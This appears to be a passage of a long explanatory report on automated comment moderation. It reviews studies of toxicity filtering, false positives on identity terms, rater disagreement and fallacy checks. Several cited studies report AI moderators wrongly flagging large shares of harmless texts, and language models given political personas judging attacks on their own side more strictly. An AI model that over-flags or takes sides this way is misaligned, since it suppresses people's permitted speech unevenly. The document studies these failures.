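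distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the clouds before and after deletion. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how widely the points spread in each direction and how the directions vary together, and Σ is the average of the two matrices. The first term grows as the centres move apart, relative to the spread. The determinant, det, condenses a matrix into one number for the cloud's overall spread, and the second term grows as the clouds come to differ in spread or shape. (The paper prints the second term without the logarithm, ln, but identical clouds would then be half a unit apart.)

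The formula is easy to check in one dimension. If two bell curves have the same spread and their centres are one standard deviation apart, the distance is 1/8, or 0.125. If the centres coincide but one curve has half the variance of the other, the distance is about 0.03.

Habibi and colleagues also deleted the same number of tweets at random, to test whether shrinking the collection was enough to change the distance. Random deletion left the distance at practically zero, whereas deleting toxic tweets increased it, and more so as the threshold fell. This control convincingly shows that the toxic tweets differed from the rest in content or wording, and that the change did not come from losing 3% or 10% of the data.

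A distance in 768 dimensions is hard to interpret by itself, so the team made two comparisons. In the first, they deleted the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud, which approximates the largest possible distortion. Deleting toxic tweets caused about 20% as much distortion. In the second, they used a topic model, software that groups texts by subject, to sort the tweets into 67 topics such as vaccines, taxes and abortion. They deleted one to five whole topics at random, 25 times for each number, and averaged the results. Deleting tweets that scored above 0.8 changed the collection about as much as deleting four topics. In both cases the distance was about 0.07 on the charts, although it is given as 0.7 in the text. The four topics contained 6% of the tweets, so deleting toxic tweets caused about the same distortion with half as many deletions.

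The deletions thinned many topics unevenly, so "four topics out of 67" does not mean that four subjects disappeared. The worst affected topic was a group of tweets that were mostly insults, but racism, Trump and Black Lives Matter also lost heavily. Leaving out the insults made almost no difference to the overall result.

About 96% of the increase in distance came from a narrower spread and only 4% from movement of the centre. Habibi and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a loss of outlying content, and therefore of positions that people express less often. This is the closest the paper comes to a finding about unpopular views, but it goes beyond what they measured. A tweet can lie far from the centre because it expresses a rare opinion or because it expresses a common one in unusual words.

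The main result held with three other embedding models, with toxicity scores from two other classifiers, with extra weight for widely shared tweets, and in German and Italian samples.

### Was it only the toxic wording?

Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so the cloud of embeddings may have shrunk only because the swear words were gone. That would not be a concern. Habibi and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

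In the first test, the team asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, to make every tweet that scored above 0.5 less toxic while changing as little as possible. The average toxicity of these tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26. The team then replaced the originals with the milder versions. If toxic wording alone explained the shift, this should have distorted the collection as much as deleting the tweets. Replacement distorted it less, and the difference grew as the threshold was lowered to include tweets that contained more than abuse. The benefit was smallest in topics where toxic language was common and closely tied to the subject's vocabulary.

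The test depends on the rephrased tweets keeping their original meaning. Habibi and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.97 between originals and rewrites, on a scale where 1 is identical, but the average pair of tweets in their data already scores around 0.7, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Some of their example rewrites lose the original point. A tweet that accused the prophet Muhammad of several crimes became a statement that he "has been described in various ways", which accuses him of nothing. The rewrite of a tweet abusing the Mexican government kept the complaint that it was ruining a beautiful country.

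The second test adjusted the embeddings instead of the tweets. The team subtracted the embedding of each mild version from that of its highly toxic original and found the ten main directions among these differences. They removed those directions from every tweet's embedding, so that its position no longer reflected how toxic it was in those directions. Then they deleted the toxic tweets again. The distortion was somewhat smaller than before but still substantial. A separate adjustment, which used regression to remove whatever the toxicity score could predict, gave similar results.

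Flattening ten directions may not remove every trace of rude wording, and the main version of this test relies on the same GPT-4o-mini rewrites as the first. Still, the two tests together make it unlikely that swear words explain the whole shift. Deleting the toxic tweets made some subjects or claims scarcer because they were more common in those tweets than in the rest.

A change in the mix of topics does not show that a viewpoint was lost. If people on both sides of an argument about racism are equally angry, deleting the heated tweets shrinks the topic but leaves its balance unchanged. A moderator could also delete one side's tweets from every topic and leave the mix of topics as it was, which is why Habibi and colleagues prefer embeddings to a simple count of topics. Their embedding distance would probably detect this, but they acknowledge that it shows only that meaning changed, not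 where or why. To find a lost viewpoint, someone would have to label tweets as for or against a position and compare the numbers before and after moderation.

The deletions were also simulated, so the study doesn't capture how users would have reacted to them. Some might have toned down their next tweet or given up, and others might have joined in because the page had become friendlier. Twitter had already removed some material under its own rules, so the study estimates the effect of additional filtering. Perspective also makes errors, which may account for an unknown part of the distortion, and that part would disappear with a better classifier.

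### Unequal penalties without a biased judge

On the page of 10,000 comments, removal rates of 15% for dissenting comments and 5% for mainstream ones could come from a perfect judge of tone or from one biased against dissent. If only 5% of comments on each side were heated, and the software removed all of those plus 100 calm dissenting comments, it would remove 150 dissenting and 450 mainstream comments, the same totals as the perfect judge. An outsider would have to read the comments themselves to tell the two cases apart.

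Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues encountered this problem in a study of Twitter suspensions, published in *Nature* in 2024. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes how they sampled 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4. Many people would take this gap as proof of political bias.

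The researchers then looked at what the two groups had shared before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of leaning left, the researchers also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have affected that group more.

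Similar ratios for bad links and suspensions are suggestive, but they don't establish why Twitter suspended any particular account. The researchers accept that some bias may have been present. They claim that unequal sanctions are not evidence of bias in either direction, and that the same would be true if liberals had shared more misinformation.

A follow-up study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), relied on the judgement of users instead of experts. It used Community Notes, a system on X that marks a post as misleading only when a diverse set of users agrees. Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The researchers found no meaningful surplus of Republicans among X's users, but the number of flagged posts also depends on how much each side posts.

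Both studies concern false information, and the first concerns whole accounts, so neither measures how a tone check affects comments. An earlier study of YouTube comments by Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020) comes closer. According to Lee and Kim, it found that moderation was generally unbiased once the researchers took hate speech and extremeness into account, but that conservative comments could still disappear at a higher rate because toxic language was more common in some political spaces. The study could therefore support both a conservative commenter's complaint that their side's comments vanished more often and a YouTube manager's claim that the moderators applied the rules evenly.

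All this work needs a measure of behaviour that doesn't come from the moderator being tested. For misinformation, a politically balanced panel can rate 60 news sites. Tone is harder to rate independently because the panel has to read the comments, and a rater who finds an opinion offensive may also find its wording rude.

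## Do automated judges mistake some people's views for bad tone?

Even a perfect judge of tone can remove more comments from one side than the other, and real software also wrongly flags some calm comments as rude. The people who wrote them can do little about it, because there is no insult to take out.

False positives can depend on who is speaking, what they are speaking about or which side they take. The newspaper's software is biased against a group of speakers if it flags a calm argument written in dialect but passes the same argument in standard English. It is biased against a topic if it flags calm comments that mention disabled residents, whichever side they support. It is biased against a viewpoint if it flags calm comments against the high street closure but passes equally calm ones in favour. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give strong evidence of topic bias, less evidence of speaker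 bias and only indirect evidence of viewpoint bias.

### Words that stand in for hostility

If people often use a word in insults, the word alone can raise the toxicity score that a trained classifier gives a comment. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues described classifiers that often flagged harmless statements such as "I'm gay". *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) traces this error to how often people online use such words in a negative context. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers could also penalise speakers of African American English more than others.

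Poorly chosen training examples can make this worse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes an older dataset in which one person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A model trained on it might learn to recognise that person's writing style instead of racism.

Those findings are about older classifiers, but commercial services still made the same kinds of mistake in 2024. That year Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services run by Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI, using four datasets already labelled for hate speech or toxicity. In a dataset of longer comments, Jigsaw's Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts, Amazon 7.5%, OpenAI 17.1%, Microsoft 20.4% and Google 58.4%. In a dataset of short posts, every service wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones. In a set of 400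 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

Such rates don't prove bias, because harmless texts about one group may be harder to judge than harmless texts about another. The team therefore compared the scores of sentences before and after replacing only the word for a marginalised group with one for the dominant group. On average, "gay" added 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to lift a comment from 0.5 to above a threshold of 0.7. The average for all LGBTQ+ terms was only 0.05, and words for Latin Americans lowered the score in most samples.

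The training data probably explain much of this. In one of the four collections, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups carried a hate label. In data like these, such words are good statistical predictors of the label, but a model that learns to rely on them will misjudge people who use them to describe themselves.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by cause. Depending on the service, dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of the errors, and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, accounted for up to 10%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the services flag a dialect speaker. Another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech. This is the closest the audit comes to a viewpoint effect, since someone who quotes an insult to condemn it uses the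 same words as the person who meant it. The two researchers thought 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives really were hateful.

Proebsting and colleagues measured how unevenly the errors fall. They ran about 568,000 texts through Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, and two language models, Claude and Llama Guard, which they prompted to act as moderators. They tagged texts that concerned any of nine groups, such as women, Christians or disabled people, and calculated for each group

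suppression ratio = false-positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false-positive rate for all texts.

A ratio of 2 means the system wrongly flags texts about that group twice as often as texts in general. For services that return scores instead of verdicts, the team compared the median scores of harmless texts.

On comments and other short posts, the highest ratio was 2.33 for Llama Guard and 1.97 for Claude, both for texts about white people. For OpenAI's verdicts it was 2.19, for texts about non-Christian religions. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of all harmless texts, so that ratio implies a rate of roughly 44% for texts about non-Christian religions. (The figures for Claude cannot all be right, because the paper also gives it an overall rate of 60%, and 1.97 times that is more than 100%.)

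Llama Guard had high ratios for texts about white people and for texts about everyone else, so the mention of race may have mattered more than which race was mentioned. But in a regression that controlled for text length and the other groups mentioned, mentioning a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a false flag by 3 to 5.4, depending on the system, compared with 0.8 to 1.25 for Christianity.

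The tags recorded whom a text was about but not who wrote it or what it argued, so this is evidence of bias against topics. The study's sample of errors comes closer to testing for bias against viewpoints. For each system, the researchers read 50 harmless short texts that it had flagged or scored highly. Politics came up in 42 of the 50 for OpenAI, 35 for Claude, 26 for Llama Guard and 25 for Google, but only 6 for Perspective.

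Those counts lack a baseline, since many of the texts that the software correctly passed may also have been political. The researchers also did not record which side each writer took. But they found biased remarks about a named group in 23 of OpenAI's 50 texts. Some of these texts probably expressed unpopular opinions that human raters had allowed and the software had flagged.

Bias against a topic can also remove a larger share of one side's comments than the other's. Suppose that all the comments on the earlier page, 1,000 dissenting and 9,000 mainstream, are calm, and that the software wrongly flags 20% of comments that mention disabled residents and 5% of the rest. If 400 of the dissenting comments mention disabled residents, the dissenters lose 80 of those and 30 others, or 11% of their total. If 900 of the mainstream comments mention them, the mainstream side loses 585 comments, or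 6.5%. A matched-pair test would not detect this difference if both comments in each pair mentioned disabled residents.

Evidence about speakers is harder to collect because a text often doesn't reveal who wrote it. For *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added explicit and implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and asked language models to classify them for hate speech. Some verdicts flipped, and the share of flips varied between ethnicities. This is a direct test of bias against speakers, but a flip can go in either direction, so it isn't necessarily a false positive.

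Swearing among friends is a related problem because harsh words can carry a friendly tone. Proebsting and colleagues noticed that Perspective's errors often involved inappropriate language that was not aimed at anyone. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on invented sentences, including some that said something kind about a group but used a slur for it. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the two work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from the French company Mistral treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to judge the overall sentiment. The stricter approach may suit a newspaper, but it would frustrate members of a forum who have reclaimed the word.

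### Do raters find opposing opinions ruder?

When raters mark opinions they dislike as rude, a classifier trained on their labels can repeat the error, because the training data doesn't distinguish these labels from accurate ones. Showing that the labels are wrong requires a more reliable judge, but people disagree a great deal about which comments need a moderator.

Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *PerspectiveMod*, asked five experts and a larger group of paid online workers whether 225 comments needed moderation. The comments came from a civic website and from a debating forum on Reddit. The experts flagged fewer than 30% of them, while some of the online workers flagged up to 90%. The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.055, where

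κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each expert flagged 30% of the comments at random, two of them would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). A kappa of 0.055 would then mean they agreed about 60% of the time, barely more than chance.

The question was broader than tone, since moderators on such sites also step in to clarify an argument or bring people back to the topic. The experts might have agreed more if asked only about rudeness. But annotators disagreed about tone too. When one commenter sarcastically apologised for "not being up to your standards", 75% of the annotators wanted a moderator to intervene. Annotators' attitudes and their experience of online discussion affected how readily they flagged comments, but the study did not test whether they were harsher on views they opposed. The disagreement between raters is a reason to distrust any single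 false-positive rate, but the study did not measure any of the three biases.

Different groups of raters also have different standards. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When people who had judged the same comments were compared, the estimated probability of wanting a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian raters, 35% for Black raters and 33% for Hispanic raters, all higher than for white raters. It was 33% for gay, lesbian and bisexual raters and 31% for others.

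Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators, varying the makeup of the teams. For each comment, one randomly chosen member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. They measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity each group perceived. Women saw a 22.5% reduction when men made up a tenth of the moderators, but only 12% when men made up nine tenths. Even with teams that matched the US population, Black users and gay, lesbian and bisexual users benefited least.

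The simulation shows whose sense of offence a moderator serves. It cannot reveal a bias against speakers or viewpoints because it doesn't show whose comments disappear. It does show that if a site recruited more tolerant raters to reduce false positives, some groups would see more comments that they find toxic. In their review of earlier research, Chen and Lee also mention a finding that algorithms and users alike disproportionately flag posts describing personal experiences of racial discrimination.

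Party politics seems to divide raters less than one might expect. In December 2023, Solomon, Hall and colleagues showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hateful posts and asked whether they would remove them. The experiment, published as *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), randomly varied the group attacked, the severity of the language, and the poster's party and position in society. Republicans and Democrats were both more willing to remove attacks on Black and Jewish people than attacks on white people, and both were harsher on more severe language. Neither side treated posters from the other party more harshly. The main exception was that only Democrats were more willing to remove attacks on Palestinians than attacks on white people.

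The parties differed more over how much to remove. For most kinds of post, including posts by Democrats and posts against white people, Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to choose removal. If raters behave this way, a pool with too many Democrats would produce a stricter moderator without singling out Republican authors. It could still remove more comments from whichever side was angrier.

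This is good evidence against simple partisan spite, but the descriptions told participants how severe the posts were. A rater has to judge that from the text, which is where mistakes are most likely. Someone could apply the same rule to both parties and still see more hostility in the other party's words. Raters are also less likely to make this mistake with open hatred than with a blunt remark about shops.

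Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, came closer to what raters do by showing 2,622 Germans and Americans mock social media posts based on real cases. The type and severity of the message again mattered most, but they also found some evidence that partisans favoured their own side.

Other kinds of content may divide people more. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) asked people about false headlines. Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and there was some evidence that Democrats preferred to leave up false headlines that helped their party. Disputes over false headlines are about what someone claims, so they may be a better guide to arguments over policy than disputes over slurs are,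 but they are a poor guide to how people perceive tone.

### Language models that take sides

A language model used as a moderator can have its own biases. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on a new method of detecting hate speech, summarises earlier comparisons of human raters and language models. In these comparisons, the raters' backgrounds and group membership shaped their judgements, while the models' biases reflected their training data and their developers' aims.

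In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues tested how political leanings could affect an AI moderator. They gave six freely available models short fictional identities, called personas, and had the models take the Political Compass Test as each one. This 62-question survey places people on two scales, economic left to right and authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the team picked 400 personas with extreme results from a pool of 200,000. The models then took on those personas and judged whether various texts were hateful.

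On general hate speech, the personas hardly changed accuracy. One mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-32B, was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one. The team then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and were already labelled as hateful. The table shows the share that two sizes of Llama 3.1 recognised as hateful.

| Target of the post | Smaller model, left persona | Smaller model, right persona | Larger model, left persona | Larger model, right persona |
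|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With a left-wing persona, the smaller model was stricter no matter who was attacked. The larger model was stricter about attacks on its persona's side. With a right-wing persona, it let through 59% of attacks on left-wingers but only 24% of attacks on right-wingers. An editor who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this difference.

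Of these studies, the persona experiment comes closest to measuring bias against a viewpoint, because people who attack left-wingers mostly disagree with them. But every political post in it was hateful, so the only possible errors were missed insults. These still matter for suppression. If a moderator misses more than half of one side's insults and a quarter of the other's, the second side loses a larger share of its insulting comments, even if no calm comments are removed.

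The personas were also extreme and deliberate. An ordinary site would not ask its moderator to play a radical, though an owner could come close by accident, by writing "you moderate a progressive community" at the top of a prompt. It is less clear whether a model leans far enough to skew its moderation without such a prompt. Civelli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, which found that older models picked up political leanings from their training text and then treated identity groups unequally. They also cite work showing that a model's apparent politics can shift with small changes in how questions are worded. A leaning that depends on wording may not produce a steady bias across thousands of comments.

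Models also differ in how strict they are, which can easily be mistaken for political bias. Fasching and Lelkes built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 groups with the same set of insults and calls to action. The groups included races, religions and 17 ideological labels. For attacks on "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 on Mistral's. At a threshold of 0.5, two of the seven systems would allow the average attack and the other five would flag it.

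Much of that gap has little to do with "woke people". Mistral's service gave hateful sentences in general 0.943, so it scored attacks on this group no more harshly than attacks on others. Perspective scored these attacks close to its overall average, at 0.508 compared with 0.514, and GPT-4o scored them lower, at 0.464 compared with 0.569. Across all seven systems, attacks on ideological groups scored 0.557 on average and attacks on racial groups 0.786. Many definitions of hate speech cover race but not political opinion, so this difference may be intentional.

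The Fasching and Lelkes experiment varies the target of an insult, so it measures bias linked to a topic. A test for bias against a viewpoint would have to compare how the same system judges attacks on opposing camps or, better still, calm comments from each camp. None of these studies tested a language model without a persona on calm comments from opposing camps.

Judgments also differ because of how the rule is worded. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see how each one applied the term. The four general-purpose models gave attacks on "woke people" average scores from 0.464 to 0.739. An owner who writes "no divisive language" leaves just as much for the model to interpret. That rule would cover a comment that the council has hidden its traffic figures, which is divisive but may be true.

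*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) similarly concludes that safety training alone is not the best explanation for differences between models, and that researchers should study censorship in systems as companies deploy them. A site owner's prompt and threshold are part of the deployed system, so the same model could treat a viewpoint fairly on one site and unfairly on another.

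### Do newer models make fewer of these mistakes?

Newer systems have not been consistently better than Perspective. On short texts, Proebsting and colleagues found that Perspective's highest suppression ratio was 1.58, for texts about LGBT people, compared with 3.26 for OpenAI's scores. They credit Perspective's lower ratio to Jigsaw's years of work on the problem. Google's maximum was only 1.20, but Google also wrongly flagged 58.4% of harmless comments in the *Lost in Moderation* audit, and a service that gives nearly everything a high score will treat groups fairly evenly even if it moderates poorly.

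OpenAI had tried to fix the identity-word problem by training on sentences that differed only in the group they named. On simple test sentences like these, its suppression ratio fell to nearly zero for seven of the nine groups, but it was still 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBT people. The benefit did not fully carry over to natural writing, where texts about non-Christian religions still had a ratio of 2.19. Real comments contain many other words associated with a group, and changing the group's name in a template doesn't address those.

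Larger models seem better at ignoring who is speaking. Malik and colleagues found them more robust when the text contained signs of the speaker's ethnicity. But a model that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow slanted ones more faithfully, and Civelli and colleagues found that larger models were more partisan when given a political persona. On the attacks against political groups, the smaller Llama model had an average kappa of 0.65 between personas from the same political quadrant and 0.56 between personas from different ones. For the larger model the figures were 0.58 and 0.41, a gap nearly twice as large.

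The general-purpose models in these experiments, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and their makers have since released several newer generations. Error rates may have risen or fallen, and a site that now replaces Perspective with a current language model cannot assume that the new model will have either the old faults or Jigsaw's corrections.

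## Do checks for fallacies and negativity catch contrarian and pessimistic arguments?

Unlike a tone check, a fallacy check can flag a polite comment. The site sends the comment to a trained classifier or a language model, along with a list of fallacies and sometimes their definitions. The software then names a fallacy or reports that there is none.

Recognising which fallacy an argument resembles is easier than deciding whether the argument is faulty. The philosopher Douglas Walton described common patterns of everyday reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for testing each kind of argument. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person cited is an expert on the subject. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an argument about climate that cites either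 a climatologist or a talk-show host. Both versions follow the same pattern, but only the one that relies on the host is a fallacy.

### Why dissent can resemble bad reasoning

People who oppose an official plan often question the motives of the experts behind it. A commenter might point out that the consultant who predicts more shoppers on the closed high street works for the firm that will lay the new paving. That fact is relevant, but mentioning it looks like an ad hominem argument, the fallacy of attacking a person instead of their reasoning. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which tests how well language models resist fallacies, includes criticism of people's "backgrounds" in its definition of ad hominem, and an employer is part of someone's background. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) lists 20 fallacies, including "doubt",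 which it briefly defines as questioning the credibility of someone or something. Under that definition, almost any challenge to an expert counts as a fallacy.

A forecast of harm can look like a slippery slope, which Ramponi and colleagues define as implying that an improbable or exaggerated consequence could follow from an action. The checker has to decide what is improbable, which is often the point in dispute. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a collection of texts for testing fallacy detection, gives the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" Some readers may take this as a plausible warning, while a reader who knows that the virus does not spread on surfaces may call it an appeal to fear.

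Unstated premises are also a problem for contrarians. Most comments have some, and readers don't mind the ones they already believe. In a town where most people think pedestrians spend more than drivers, a supporter of the closure can write, "Fewer cars will bring more shoppers." An opponent who writes, "Fewer cars will kill the shops" also leaves out a premise about where customers come from, but readers are more likely to notice the gap. Software that learned from such readers could plausibly treat the two comments differently too, though the studies discussed below do not test this.

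Checks for other commonly listed fallacies, such as appeals to tradition, authority and popular opinion, probably flag the majority more often. For example, "Everyone knows that pedestrian streets work" appeals to popular opinion, which a lone dissenter is unlikely to do. A fallacy check could therefore flag either side more often, depending on which fallacies it looks for and how people argue on that site.

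### One forecast, argued well and badly

Consider this pessimistic comment about the high street:

"Most of our shops' customers come by car, according to a survey of 2,000 people on the high street. If we close the street to cars, those customers will go to the retail park. Most shops here barely break even, so several will shut, and the empty windows will put off people who come on foot."

If the survey was sound and the shops are struggling, this is a reasonable argument. But if the survey had been done in the town's multistorey car park instead of on the high street, almost everyone there would have come by car, so it would be weak evidence about the shops' customers. The argument would then be unsound, although nearly every word would be the same. Software that recognises only a chain of worsening consequences would label both versions as slippery slopes.

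The strength of such a chain depends on the probability of each step, given the steps before it:

P(whole chain) = P(drivers leave) × P(shops shut, if drivers leave) × P(walkers leave, if shops shut).

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the whole chain has a probability of about 50%. If few customers actually drive, losing them might give the shops only a 0.1 chance of shutting, and the chain's probability falls to about 6%. A capable language model may well detect the problem with a survey in a car park, but neither it nor most readers can tell from the comment whether the shops barely break even.

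### The fallacy fork

In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue that this difficulty, which they call the fallacy fork, affects nearly every fallacy on the standard lists. A definition strict enough to condemn an argument rarely fits anything people say, while a looser one fits many real arguments, including reasonable ones.

One of their examples is post hoc reasoning, which infers that one event caused another because it came first. The inference is invalid if it claims certainty, but hardly anyone means it that way. People usually mean that the first event probably caused the second, which can be sensible. Someone who eats a wild mushroom and feels sick a few hours later has good reason to blame the mushroom. Someone who takes a homeopathic pill and recovers from a cold in three days has much less reason to credit the pill, because colds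 pass anyway and the pill has no plausible way of working. Both arguments have the same form. An opponent of the high-street plan who points to shops that failed after a nearby town banned cars could be right or wrong for similar reasons.

Boudry and colleagues also defend some attacks on people's motives, such as suspicion of medical researchers paid by drug companies. An example with probabilities shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose an independent consultant would forecast more shoppers 80% of the time if the plan was going to attract them and 20% if it wasn't. A reader who started with even odds should be 80% confident after hearing the forecast. Now suppose a consultant paid by the paving firm would make that forecast 95% of the time when it was true and 80% when it was false. The same reader should then be only about 54% confident. The firm's payment removes most of the reason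 to believe the forecast, though it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

Boudry later recalled in Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy* that clear examples of fallacies are surprisingly hard to find in real life, so students assigned to find some lower the bar. A site owner who gives a language model a list of fallacies and asks which one a comment contains may be giving it a similar assignment.

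Not everyone accepts Boudry's conclusion that fallacy theory should be abandoned. The NESS (2017), a sceptics' website, agrees that the fork exists but disagrees about what it means for practical critical thinking. That reply is fair when a person names a fallacy as a reason to examine an argument more closely, but weaker when software uses the name as a reason to block a comment, because a person may never examine the argument.

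The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, arguing that disputes rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy. Even if lockdowns hurt the economy, he writes, whether they were bad depends on how much harm they did, what benefits they brought and how much weight people give to civil rights. He also recalls a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. Some people gave a lot of weight to a theoretical argument that AI could rapidly become far more intelligent, while others distrusted such arguments and expected change to be slow, as it usually is. Neither group was committing a fallacy, so a fallacy check would not have helped them.

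Alexander's main target was software that maps arguments as networks of claims. Joyce replied for the Society Library, which makes such maps, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a post that Claude had rewritten in Alexander's style. Joyce argues that a good map gives each of those further questions its own place, with evidence and counterarguments. The Society Library's map of the debate over California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, and took about 8,000 hours of research. But Joyce concedes that named fallacies are usually red herrings. The reply therefore defends argument maps well but doesn't support fallacy checks. A map could help a contrarian by setting out the premises that other readers don't share, but few newspapers could spend 8,000 hours mapping a debate about a high street.

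### What a fallacy check could do well

A fallacy check would have many personal attacks to catch. Shea, Omapang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ad hominem attacks*, analysed more than 6,500 replies to comments on news videos on YouTube and Twitter. They identified seven ways people tried to stop others from saying something, and personal attacks were the most common. A check that asked the attackers to answer the comment instead could improve the discussion and protect dissenters, who may have many opponents and therefore receive many attacks.

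Still, a personal attack is often just an insult, with no argument that could be fallacious. A tone check can already catch "only a fool would close the high street". The fallacy check can also catch polite comments that dismiss an argument because of who made it, but in those cases a legitimate challenge to someone's credibility is hardest to distinguish from a fallacy. Shea and colleagues note that people sometimes attack a speaker who is spreading falsified evidence in order to discredit them.

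Fallacy checks are safer when used to advise than to block. Arizona State University's *When facts aren’t enough* describes Skeptik, a browser tool that uses language models to identify and explain fallacies in online news articles. If Skeptik wrongly labels a forecast a slippery slope, readers can still see the forecast and judge for themselves. Similarly, a comment system could prompt the opponent of the closure to explain why the shops depend on drivers, but publish the comment regardless of the answer. The explanation might supply a missing premise and make an unpopular argument more persuasive.

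### How well do people agree about fallacies?

Ramponi and colleagues had two experts mark every fallacy in 1,440 popular Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. The experts spent about 380 person-hours on five rounds of marking and discussion, correcting errors but keeping their genuine disagreements. They scored 0.62 for agreement on which passages were fallacious and 0.54 when the type of fallacy also had to match, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even after all that discussion, the experts disagreed fairly often, so a commenter who disputes a verdict may have a reasonable case.

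The experts also found about 3.8 fallacies per tweet on average. Just over half of their labels were for loaded language, appeals to emotion or name-calling. A site that used this list to decide what to publish would probably reject much ordinary political discussion, and its fallacy check would largely be a check on tone.

Helwe and colleagues provide an earlier comparison between people and software. They relabelled 200 texts and allowed more than one correct answer where a passage was open to interpretation. They scored performance with F1, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of fallacies found:

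F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-3.5, the best of the language models that Helwe and colleagues tested, scored 0.63 at telling fallacious passages from others and 0.14 at naming the exact fallacy. Four people who labelled a sample of 20 texts averaged 0.75 and 0.19. The scores for naming fallacies are low partly because the list of possible labels is long. The models are now several generations old, but people also made many errors, so better software would not remove all the difficulty. Helwe and colleagues warned against using models trained to identify fallacies to flag texts without a manual check.

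### How often does software flag sound arguments?

A 2026 competition run by Touché, which organises contests in argument analysis, gives a better idea of what newer systems can do. Teams had to separate fallacies from sound arguments, using real arguments from Reddit. According to Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers chose each sound argument because its reasoning resembled a particular fallacy. This makes the task harder than ordinary moderation, but a good test of whether software can tell a reasonable warning from a slippery slope.

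According to the results that Touché (2026) published in July, the winning system found 78% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments. Other teams' systems wrongly flagged between 13% and 55%. The organisers' own simple language-model baseline flagged 77% of the fallacies and 77% of the sound arguments, so it could not tell them apart. When the task was to name the type of fallacy, the baseline labelled most of the examples as slippery slopes, and only 14% of the arguments with that label were. A pessimist would do badly under such a moderator. (Some systems scored above 90% in a separate part of the competition, but there the organisers had rewritten the arguments to make the correct answers more obvious.)

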